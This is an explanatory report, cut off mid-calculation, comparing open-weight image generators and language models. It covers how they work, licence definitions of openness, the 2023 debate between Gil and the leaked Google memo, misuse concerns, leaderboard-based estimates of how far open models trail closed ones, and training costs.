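# Open image generators and open language models compared as a test of whether open release works

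## Two kinds of model and the claim that openness suits only one

An image generator, also called a text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written description. A language model produces text, and chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on one. A company that builds either kind can keep the model on its own servers and sell access to it, so that customers send requests and receive pictures or text. A model available only in this way is a closed model. The company can instead publish the trained model as a file, which anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter.

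Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the start-up Stability AI released in August 2022, made downloadable models famous. In March 2023 a capable language model called LLaMA leaked from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and people soon compared the two cases and drew opposite lessons. Some argued that openness works for images because image models cost little to train and the money at stake is modest, while language models would stay with the companies that could afford them. Others argued that language models were about to go through the same change as image models. Both arguments depend on facts about how the models work and on a loose use of the word "open".

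### From tokens to text, from noise to pictures

Developers train a language model on a single task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The model computes a probability $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for every token that could come at position $t$, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, appends it, and predicts again, as Meta explained in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023).

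LLaMA is a useful example because its makers described it in detail. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported four versions trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four fifths of them from crawls of the web. For a fixed amount of training compute, a certain balance between model size and amount of text gives the best results. The team made the unusual choice to train fairly small models for longer than that balance recommends, because a model that many people will use also has to run on little compute. Their 13-billion-weight version ran on a single graphics processor and beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times as large, on most tests.

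Stable Diffusion starts with random noise over the whole canvas and removes it in steps until a picture remains, rather than building the picture piece by piece. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, called latent diffusion. It begins with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture and the other restores it. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the compression shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, takes 786,432 numbers, and its compressed version takes 16,384.

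The denoising happens on that small grid. During training the developers take a compressed picture, add a random amount of noise, and have a network guess the noise they added. A text encoder turns the picture's caption into numbers, and the denoising network draws on those numbers as it works, so that it learns which pictures go with which words. Training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

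where $z_t$ is the compressed picture with noise at level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise the developers added, $\tau(y)$ is the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess. To make a new picture, the program draws pure noise, lets the network clean it up over a few dozen steps under the guidance of the user's description, and expands the result to full size.

The compression matters for the argument about openness because it sharply reduced the computation that diffusion models needed. Most of the bits in a digital photograph record detail that no viewer notices, and earlier diffusion models spent computation on all of it. Rombach and colleagues cited 150 to 1,000 processor-days for training the strongest of them. Their method left the unnoticed detail to the autoencoder, and they named wider access as one purpose of the method.

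Training either kind of model produces a long list of numbers called weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that, combined with a model's architecture, produce an output from a given input. Anyone who has the weights and a modest amount of code has the model. The number of weights varies enormously. Stable Diffusion's denoising network has 860 million, according to CompVis, the university research group behind it. The whole model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory at launch, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so a good gaming computer could run it. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that ranked among the most powerful downloadable ones in August 2026 according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026),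 has 2.8 trillion.

People who hold a model's weights can do things that customers of a closed service cannot. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They often do this with a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that changes the output without retraining the whole model. They can also remove any filter that came with the model. The developer cannot see what they do or take the weights back.

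### Open weights, open source and research licences

"Open" covers several different arrangements, of which open source is the strictest. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI, anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few famous models qualify. OSPO Alliance (2025), a European group that promotes open source inside organisations, listed Meta's Llama models, Mixtral from the French firm Mistral and IBM's Granite among those that do not.

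Open weights is a less demanding standard, met when anyone can download the trained numbers and run them, whatever the licence then allows. James Landay, a director at Stanford's AI institute, calls this "open distribution" because outsiders still cannot see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does. That is a serious limitation for a scientist who wants to audit a model, but it may hardly matter to someone who wants to make pictures or run an assistant at home, which is presumably why the loose usage caught on.

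Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, although people routinely call it open source. Its licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, permits commercial use but prohibits certain applications. Willison (2022), a programmer who wrote about the model a week after its release, gave as examples generating false information, discriminating against individuals and giving medical advice. *How Open Source is eating AI*, a Latent Space essay from the same year, pointed out that restrictions on use are incompatible with the licences the Initiative approves.

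A research licence lets people download the weights but forbids commercial use without a separate agreement. Meta's terms for LLaMA were stricter, allowing only noncommercial use by applicants whom Meta approved case by case. Meta kept that control for about a week, until a file with the weights appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March 2023, as reported in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta did not deny the leak and sent takedown requests, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The licence still constrained anyone who cared about complying with it, above all companies, but hobbyists could from then on use LLaMA as an open-weight model.

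Licence terms can now differ within a single product family. Black Forest Labs, which Robin Rombach of the latent diffusion paper co-founded and leads, released its FLUX.2 klein image models in January 2026. The version with 4 billion weights has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so businesses may use it freely. The 9-billion version is for non-commercial use only, as noted in The Decoder's *FLUX.2 small brings AI image generation and editing to consumer graphics cards*, and businesses have to buy a licence. The larger FLUX.2 dev is also non-commercial, and the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records no list of data sources for it and notes that downloading it requires approval.

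Regulators have started to set their own definitions of openness. According to WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a model is exempt from certain duties under EU law only if its licence allows unrestricted access, use, modification and distribution and its provider does not make money from it. The Commission counts dual licensing as making money. FLUX.2 dev, which is free for hobbyists but not for businesses, would presumably not qualify, and Stable Diffusion's list of forbidden uses would also be a problem. The number of "open" models therefore depends on the definition. A fair comparison of image and language models has to use the same definition for both, and open weights is the only one broad enough to include the models people argued about in 2023.

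### Gil's case for a split

The investor Elad Gil's early 2023 essay *AI Platforms, Markets, & Open Source* gave the fullest version of the claim that the two fields would diverge. He started with cost, guessing that the latest Stable Diffusion had taken at most a few million dollars of processor time, and perhaps only a few hundred thousand. For language models, he guessed up to about ten million dollars for GPT-3, tens of millions to a hundred million for GPT-4, and eventually a billion for some later generation.

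People judge pictures by taste, and a flawed picture can still be useful. Gil wrote that swapping two pixels may leave an image just as good, while swapping two words can change the meaning of a paragraph. This suggests that a cheaper, somewhat worse model is good enough for many people who want images but not good enough for many who want text.

Gil's remaining premise was that language models might be "up to a few orders of magnitude" more important economically than image generators in the very near term. Language is part of search, office work, law, finance and programming. Economic value on that scale pays for ever larger training runs, and each one makes keeping up more expensive.

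Gil reasoned that if the newest language model costs a billion dollars to train, matching the one before it might cost a tenth of that, and matching the one before that a hundredth. Developers with less money could therefore always afford an older generation, and would stay a roughly constant distance behind the leaders. He compared this to microprocessors in the 1990s, when Intel stayed two or three years ahead of competitors such as AMD and older chips found plenty of uses at a fraction of the price. He expected open language models to trail by a generation or two, which he put at one to two years in one place and one to three in another.

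Gil allowed two exceptions, which later retellings tend to omit. A government, a Gulf sovereign wealth fund, or a large company that gains from wider use of AI might pay for open language models, much as IBM had funded Linux to its own benefit. If progress levelled off, open models would catch up regardless of who paid for them. He also thought language models one generation behind would be "incredibly useful", so he was not claiming that openness fails for language. For images, he expected a mixture of open and closed models, with open ones continuing to matter.

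The premise about cost is a factual claim that accounts of actual training runs can settle. The premise about errors is weaker, because pixels are the wrong unit for judging images. Users notice larger failures, and the Stable Diffusion model card lists several: the model could not render legible text, had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue sphere, and might get faces wrong. An advertising designer cannot use a poster with garbled lettering, but plenty of text, such as a first draft, a joke or small talk, still works with a misplaced word. Tolerance for error seems to depend on the job at least as much as on the medium.

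The market premise supports a prediction about the lag between open and closed models better than it supports one about who survives. A small market gives closed companies less reason to outspend everyone, which helps open models keep up, but it also leaves less money for whoever trains the next open model. A vast market in language gives rich companies a motive to sponsor open models against a rival, which is Gil's own exception.

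### The Google memo's case for a common path

The opposite argument came from a leaked internal document by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* on 4 May 2023. They confirmed that the document was authentic, but stressed that it was one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it.

The Google researcher argued that open language models might follow the path of open image generators because the two fields shared the same conditions. In both, outsiders had obtained a sufficiently good model, Stable Diffusion through release and LLaMA through a leak. Both fields had also just had a breakthrough in scale. For images it was latent diffusion, and for language it was the Chinchilla result, named after a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, that a smaller model trained on more text outperforms a larger one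 trained with the same amount of computation. In both fields, LoRA let an individual adapt the model in under a day for about $100. Under these conditions, Stable Diffusion had acquired marketplaces, user interfaces and product integrations that OpenAI's closed image generator DALL-E never had, and DALL-E had become "increasingly irrelevant". The researcher wrote that whether the same thing would happen with language models "remains to be seen".

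The commercial forecast was that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one of comparable quality existed. Small models that thousands of people improved every week would overtake giant ones that a company retrained from scratch, since each retraining discards the improvements made to the old version. On this view, Google should publish weights for some small models of its own.

The evidence was a timeline of about six weeks. Nine days after the leak, someone had LLaMA running very slowly on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Six days later it ran on a MacBook at a practical speed. In early April a Berkeley group released Koala, a fine-tuned model, and found that more than half the time people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. In mid-April the volunteers of Open Assistant reported that people preferred their model 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT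 51.7%.

These results are weaker than they look. "Preferred it or had no preference" counts ties in favor of the new model. For Vicuna, another model in the timeline, the developers had GPT-4 grade the answers, a method the Google researcher called suspect. Conversations with volunteers also test a model's tone and fluency more than its ability to do difficult work.

The argument has a larger gap. Koala's and Vicuna's developers spent a few hundred dollars at most because Meta had already paid for LLaMA. Fine-tuning reshapes what a base model can do, but the memo gives no good reason to think that enough of it would turn one generation of base model into the next. The researcher recognized this problem and pointed to the chip company Cerebras, which in March 2023 trained open models from scratch, so that the community no longer depended on LLaMA. But those models followed the design of GPT-3,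 which was almost three years old by then, so they were about as far behind the leaders as Gil had predicted.

So the two writers disagreed less about structure than about whether anyone would keep supplying base models. If somebody keeps giving away expensive base models, the rapid public improvement described in the memo could continue, and Gil's exception for a large backer would also apply. If nobody does, people will keep making cheap adaptations of an ageing model. Image generators also depended on a backer. Stability AI had paid for the computation behind Stable Diffusion, and the Latent Space essay noted in 2022 that nobody outside the company knew how it meant to earn its money back.

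### The objection from misuse

Gil hardly discussed harm, and the Google researcher treated preventing it as hopeless, remarking that websites offered art models "with no restrictions whatsoever" and that text models would soon follow. Three MIT researchers, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, had already made harm their central concern in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, written in 2022, within months of Stable Diffusion's release.

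Casper and colleagues began with the steps OpenAI had taken to control DALL-E 2. It had removed offensive material from the training data, hired outsiders to look for problems, kept the weights private, screened prompts for explicit content and the names of famous people, filtered the generated images, and banned persistent offenders. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive images from the model, though their evidence was mostly anecdotes from Reddit.

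OpenAI described DALL-E 2 in a paper in April 2022, and in August Stability AI released a comparable model with its weights, which had leaked a few days earlier. The model's safety filter worked poorly, and users could switch it off. People were soon making realistic pornography with the model. The main concern was sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, because new fine-tuning tools needed only three to five photographs of a person. Earlier methods had needed more pictures, more time or more skill.

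They extended their conclusion beyond images, arguing that a developer's safeguards protect nobody once someone else has built an equivalent model without them, and that merely showing something is possible encourages others to build it. Image generators went from a careful original to an unrestricted copy in under five months, and they argued that the same could happen with systems that do worse damage. They asked developers to narrow what a model can do, limit access to it, and publish a full account of its harms and benefits before releasing it.

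One reader who replied under the essay objected that the authors had not counted victims, and that early film would have failed the same weighing of harms and benefits. Another noted that people commit sex crimes with cameras, yet society does not restrict cameras for that reason. A further suggestion was to punish the making of such pictures and leave the tool alone. The authors answered that they did not want a government ban, and that delay is valuable because it gives lawmakers and safety researchers time. The missing count is the most damaging objection, because Casper and colleagues showed convincingly that the new tools made abuse easier but did not show how much abuse had increased.

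The following year, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley extended the objection to language models in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, citing the LLaMA leak alongside the abuse of Stable Diffusion. They reported that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son begging a parent for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. They also granted that people had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and obscene text about children. But they argued that openness was worse because a company can update a closed model when abuse appears, while nobody can update copies already in circulation. Such comparisons can easily go wrong, as one of their figures shows. To show what Stable Diffusion had done, they cited a share of 96% from a count of deepfake videos that Casper and colleagues date to 2019, so the figure describes a problem that existed three years before the model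 did.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Each of these arguments commits its author to something observable.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gil: language costs too much for most open developers | Open image models stay close to closed ones; open language models trail by one to two years | A short lag in language without any large backer, or a long lag in images |
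| The memo that Patel and Ahmad published: both fields share a structure | Open language models catch up through cheap adaptation, and customers stop paying for closed ones | A lasting lag despite masses of fine-tuned models; growing income from closed models |
| Casper and colleagues: open copies cancel the safeguards of the original | Abuse moves to open models, and the pattern recurs outside images | Little abuse beyond what older tools and closed services already allowed; safeguards that survive release |

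If open language models trail closed ones by only a short time while large companies or governments pay for the training, that result would fit Gil's exception and the memo's forecast equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to know who paid and whether the improvement came from new base models or from the public's adaptations.

The question "Does open release work?" is too vague for this evidence because the writers meant different things by success. Gil was thinking about quality and cost, the Google researcher about use and revenue, and Casper and colleagues about victims. Four criteria cover all of these concerns.

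The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of quality and an open model reaching it. Its length depends heavily on the level chosen. The Latent Space author put the open response to GPT-3 at ten months, because the volunteer group EleutherAI published GPT-Neo in March 2021. But GPT-Neo had at most 2.7 billion weights against GPT-3's 175 billion, and BLOOM, a freely downloadable model of GPT-3's size, arrived in July 2022, more than two years after GPT-3. By that stricter standard, the lag was much longer for language models than for image models, where Stable Diffusion followed DALL-E 2 by four months, and Gil's forecast fairly reflected the record when he made it.

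The next requirement is a producer who can keep paying for development. People can keep using the weights on their computers after the maker goes bankrupt, but the weights do not improve by themselves, so users of an abandoned model fall behind as fast as closed companies improve theirs. Whoever pays does not need to profit from the model itself, and could be a chip maker, a state or an advertising company, as long as its reasons for paying last beyond one release.

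Users must also be able to run and adapt what they download. They need suitable hardware, a licence that permits the intended use, and tools that don't require a research background. A hosting company may be able to run a model with trillions of weights when it is impractical for a person with a laptop. A research licence has roughly the opposite effect, since it allows hobbyists to use the model but not businesses.

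The last criterion is that the harm a release adds can be limited. This added harm, called marginal risk, is the harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools, including closed services, so a total count of abuse does not measure it. Whether the harm can be limited is a separate question from how large it is. A developer can change a closed model at any time, but limits on an open model have to be in the weights from the start or apply elsewhere, for instance to websites that share models or people who publish the pictures.

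The same feature can make a release do well on one criterion and badly on another. Stable Diffusion's first release did very well on running and adapting. It fitted on a consumer graphics card, the licence allowed commercial use, and outsiders took 12 days to produce an open version of DreamBooth, a Google method for teaching an image generator a particular subject's appearance from a handful of photographs. By October 2022 they had cut its memory needs to 8 gigabytes. A shopkeeper could use it to put a product into any scene, and a parent could do the same with the family dog, but someone could also use it to make sexual pictures of a classmate. The filter that might have stopped this ran on the user's machine, and Stability AI had announced at launch that the filter's settings "can be readily adjusted".

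## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

To measure the lag, testers have to decide when an open model has caught up. There is no single correct picture to check a model's output against, so they ask people to vote. Each voter sees two pictures that different models made from the same description and picks the better one. The models' names are hidden so that their reputations don't influence the vote. After thousands of votes on many different pairs, the site running the contest can rank all the models.

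### How votes become ratings

The rankings use Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often voters prefer one to the other. If model A has the rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, A's expected share of the votes is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Two models with the same rating split the votes evenly. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model 64% of the votes, a lead of 200 gives it 76%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so a site could add 500 points to every rating without changing them. For this reason, a score in one table can't be meaningfully subtracted from a score in another.

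The formula also predicts the result for two models that no voter has compared. It assumes that preferences add up, so that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C by a wider margin. This is a simplification, since one model may be better at portraits and another at posters. A rating averages over whatever mix of descriptions the site uses.

### The best open image model in late 2026

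The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models and publishes rankings of them. On 29 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked 165 image models. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1,195 points. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, had 1,035 points and came eighteenth, behind seventeen closed ones. The gap of 160 points gives

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-160/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.398} \approx 0.72$$

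so voters should prefer the closed model about 72% of the time. The margins of error on the two ratings allow for anything from about 69% to 74%. Put the other way round, someone who downloads Qwen-Image-2.1 gets the better picture in more than a quarter of contests with the best closed model.

A newer ranking also puts a closed model ahead. It comes from Arena, a website where people vote on the output of many kinds of AI model. In Arena's table for art, which dates from late November 2026 at the earliest, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst had a rating of 1,422, and Qwen-Image-2.1, still the best open model, was at "86% of the frontier score". That percentage means very little, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Converted to a rating, it is roughly 1,220, and the gap of about 200 points would give the closed model 76% of the votes between the two.

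### Converting ratings into months

A share of votes shows how much better one model is, but not how long the other will take to catch up. An open model's lag can be measured as the number of months between its release and that of the earliest closed model with at least the same rating. In the September table, the earliest closed model rated above Qwen-Image-2.1 is Google's Nano Banana Pro, the image version of its language model Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Qwen-Image-2.1 came out in September 2026, so it trails by about ten months.

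The same calculation works for earlier open models, all with ratings from that one table.

| Open model | Rating | Best closed model at the time | Expected votes for the closed model | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | 455 | DALL-E 2 (542) | 62% | DALL-E 2, September 2022 | 1 month |
| Stable Diffusion XL, July 2023 | 677 | DALL-E 2 (542) | 31% | None listed | None |
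| FLUX.1 dev, August 2024 | 841 | FLUX.1 pro (890) | 57% | Midjourney v6, December 2023 | 8 months |
| FLUX.2 dev, November 2025 | 1,000 | Nano Banana Pro (1,100) | 64% | GPT Image 1, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, September 2026 | 1,035 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (1,195) | 72% | Nano Banana Pro, November 2025 | 10 months |

The lag in the early rows depends on which date is used for DALL-E 2. Voters prefer DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion 1.5 by a clear margin. The first open model to match it was Stable Diffusion 2.1 in December 2022, which tied with it at 548 points to DALL-E 2's 542. The lag is three months counting from September 2022, when Artificial Analysis dates DALL-E 2, and eight months counting from OpenAI's paper in April.

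Stable Diffusion XL then ranks above every closed model in the table, but probably only because Artificial Analysis lists no version of Midjourney before v6. Midjourney, a popular closed image service, was already well established by then. When v6 appears, it is well ahead of every open model. *Image Generators in the Arena*, a DeepLearning.AI article from the early months of the Artificial Analysis contest, reported that Midjourney v6 won 71% of its matches, while the open model Playground v2.5 was barely behind OpenAI's DALL-E 3 HD. So in 2024 an open image model could nearly match OpenAI's and still be well behind the best closed model.

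The gap has widened since November 2025. The rating of the best open image model rose by 35 points in ten months, while that of the best closed model rose by 95. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 points over the company's previous image model, enough to win 61% of votes against that model.

### How far to trust the image lag

A lag in months is more sensitive to small errors in scores than a gap in points. Ideogram 4.0, an open model from June 2026, scored 1,011 in its higher-quality setting. GPT Image 1 scored 1,010, one point too low to count as a match, so the first closed model at Ideogram's level is ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 from September 2025, and the lag is nine months. Ideogram's rating has a margin of error of seven points, and if it had scored one point lower, GPT Image 1 would have counted as a match and the lag would have been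 fourteen months.

The measured gap depends even more on the date of the snapshot. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1,339 and the best open model, the agentic version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, at 1,230. By September their ratings were 1,171 and 993. Both fell because the scale had changed, but the gap also grew, from 109 points to 178. Extra votes would not normally move two established models that far apart, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed its prompts or how it computed the scores.

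The estimated lag differs greatly between the two rankings. In June, only four models ranked above Cosmos3-Super, an open model from May 2026. The oldest of the four was from December 2025, which put Cosmos3-Super five months behind. In September, it ranked below GPT Image 1, which is thirteen months older, so its lag grew to thirteen months. FLUX.2 dev was not among the top three open models in June, but it outscored all three in September. Ten months is the best current estimate for image models, though six or twelve would also be reasonable.

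Votes also reflect taste, and a developer can train a model to suit it. Arena (2026) showed this in *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* by training FLUX.2 dev further on five million votes from its own site, combined with scores for meeting explicit criteria. The model rose to second place on the live image ranking. Arena did the same with Ideogram 4, which then passed every open model on the public list.

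The open models may already have been able to make pictures as good as the closed ones and lacked only training in what people like. Or voters may reward a certain look, which a model can learn without improving in other ways. Either way, part of the 160-point gap reflects how a developer finished the model, and further training can remove that part. This supports the leaked Google memo's argument that adapting an existing model can achieve a lot, although few hobbyists have five million votes to train on.

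Developers' own rankings deserve less weight than public ones. In October 2026 Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a small open model that came first among open models in "internal evaluations", ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1. It also beat the only two closed models in the comparison, Ideogram V4.5 and the company's own FLUX.2 pro, which was fortieth in the September table. The company reported a gain of 91 points over its earlier FLUX.2 klein 9B, which had 941 in that table. That would put the new model about level with Qwen-Image-2.1, if the gain held with a different set of voters. It is probably a very good open model, but the test gives no evidence that it has caught up with the closed leaders.

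The company's earlier record is a reason for caution. When it launched FLUX.1 in 2024, about 800 people judged the pictures in its internal tests. *Out of the Black Forest* reported that FLUX.1 pro and the downloadable FLUX.1 dev ranked first and second for visual quality. But in the public votes of September 2026, FLUX.1 dev is 33 points below Midjourney v6, which is eight months older.

### The lag in language

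Many language tasks have right answers, so a computer can grade them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

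The measured lag depends on how Epoch defines "significantly". Epoch recalculated the index many times with resampled test results and treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months. The definition matters when scores are close. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159.

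The image lags above follow the strict rule, so the fairer comparison is with Epoch's six-month average for language. Repeating Epoch's calculation for images over the same five months, using the September ratings, gives an average lag of about eleven months. FLUX.2 dev was the best open image model throughout, and GPT Image 1 had passed its level in April 2025, so the lag grew from nine months in January to thirteen in May. However, GPT Image 1's lead over FLUX.2 dev is barely larger than the margin of error. If the two count as level, the image average drops to about six months, against four for language under Epoch's more lenient rule. Open image models trail by more under both rules, but the difference may be as small as two months.

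Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, made a later estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each open model, he looked up the day its weights became public and found the first closed model that had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

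Raschka's figures for earlier releases are 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The Llama figure may be too low. OpenAI launched GPT-4o 71 days before Llama's release, in May 2024, the same month Raschka's data start, so an older closed model might have reached Llama's level earlier.

Other evidence suggests that open language models did start far behind. The newsletter SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and scored Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, at 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7. According to the newsletter, open models closed that gap only with Llama 3.1 405B, sixteen months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Gil's forecast of a one-to-two-year lag was right for a while.

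The lag began to shrink around the end of 2024. In SemiAnalysis' comparison, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 that December, almost matching the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applied Raschka's method to a different index and matched DeepSeek V3 with the older Claude 3 Opus, which gave a lag of almost ten months, the longest on its chart. The lag on that chart then shrank to between two and three and a half months, where it still stood in June 2026. Epoch AI's figures instead show a slight increase, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months for 2026.

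All of these estimates probably understate how far open models trail. Epoch warned that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* measured the gap on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and found that open models trailed by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. If the private benchmarks are more accurate, open language models are about as far behind closed ones as open image models are.

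Every measured lag also leaves out unreleased closed models. Epoch noted that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, and Raschka noted that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. This matters for judging what companies can build, but not for choosing a model to use. An index also averages over many skills, so the lag in one skill, such as hacking, can differ from the average.

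### Chat, web pages and longer jobs

Language models also compete in blind votes, so they can be compared more directly with image generators. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leading Arena's text ranking for 23 to 29 November 2026 with 1,527 points, while Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model, had 1,488. A gap of 39 points gives the closed model 56% of the votes, a difference most Kimi K3 users would hardly notice. In early September, IT之家 had reported a gap of 18 points, or 53%.

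But chat votes have become an imprecise measure of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open model on Raschka's index, yet it scored five points below its predecessor on Arena. Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models on the index but was a point behind Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, on Arena. Voters apparently can't tell these models apart in ordinary conversation, or they care about something other than ability. IT之家 likewise warned that the ranking reflects users' preferences and is not an absolute test of ability.

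When the ratings are this close together, a small gap in votes can still mean a long lag. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and has a lower rating than Opus 4.6, so by the method used for images it was at least five months behind at release. By Raschka's index, the lag was 95 days.

The gap is wider on harder tasks. Arena also asks people to judge web pages that language models build, and in late November Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,822 points on that task against 1,683 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That difference corresponds to 69% of the votes for the closed model, close to the 72% for images. The comparison with images is loose because the voters and tasks differ, but it suggests that chat ratings understate how far open language models trail closed ones.

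The gap is wider still on Arena's ranking of agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. This ranking uses "net improvement" instead of Elo ratings. Net improvement is an estimate, based on data from real sessions, of how much a particular model improves results, separate from the effect of the other software involved. The signals include whether the user confirmed that the task had succeeded, how praise compared with complaints, and how well the model followed directions.

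In late November Claude Fable 5.2 had a net improvement of 27.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 3.9%. In an earlier table, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 had 20.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open model among those offering the most for their price, had 5.1%. These percentages do not convert into vote shares or months, but a gap that big is hard to reconcile with the idea that open models are only three months behind in everything. Someone who wants help with a letter loses very little by using an open model, but still has a strong reason to pay for a closed one when handing over a long piece of work.

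Rankings at the top also change within weeks. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October. Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55 on its main index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Open models appeared to have almost caught up that week, but six weeks later the best public closed model was clearly ahead again.

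### Whether the order of 2023 has reversed

On the published measures, open models are now closer to the leaders in language than in images, the reverse of what Gil expected. The best open language model trails by three to six months, and the best open image model by about ten.

The reversal is less certain than it looks from those numbers. Private benchmarks would put open language models eight to ten months behind closed ones, which erases the difference between language and images, and the June version of the image ranking would put open image models five months behind. The agent ranking shows a wide gap between open and closed language models on the hardest tasks. The evidence supports, with some confidence, the conclusions that open image models have lost the advantage both sides of the 2023 argument took for granted, and that the lag of a year or more in language did not last.

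The Google memo predicted that open language models would narrow the gap with closed ones through cheap public improvement of small models. Most of the gap has closed, but the open models that closed it, including DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi series, are large new base models from well-funded companies. The clearest recent success for cheap adaptation is an image generator, Arena's retrained FLUX.2 dev.

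## Adding up what training costs

Gil's forecast was based on a guess that language models cost far more to train than image generators. Developers of several open models have since published how much computing they used, and their training costs can be estimated from those figures.

### From graphics processors to dollars

To train a model, a developer keeps hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) busy for weeks. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one processor working for one hour, and the simplest bill is

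$$\text{cost} = \text{GPU-hours} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

CompVis reported that training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, which is about 24 days with 256 chips running. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, put the market price at about $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. That is $4 an hour for each chip. A year later, the developers of PixArt-α, a cheaper image model, priced the same 150,000 hours at $320,000.

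Both prices are right, since rents vary with the provider, the length of the contract and the year. But a comparison of two models in dollars can be off by a factor of two even when both figures are accurate. Comparing GPU-hours is safer as long as both models used the same chip. Nvidia's later H100, and the H800 it made for the Chinese market, can do about three times as much arithmetic per second as an A100.

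To compare across chips, one has to count the arithmetic itself, in single operations called FLOP:

$$C = \text{GPU-hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training actually achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. An A100 can do $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so at 30% utilisation Stable Diffusion took

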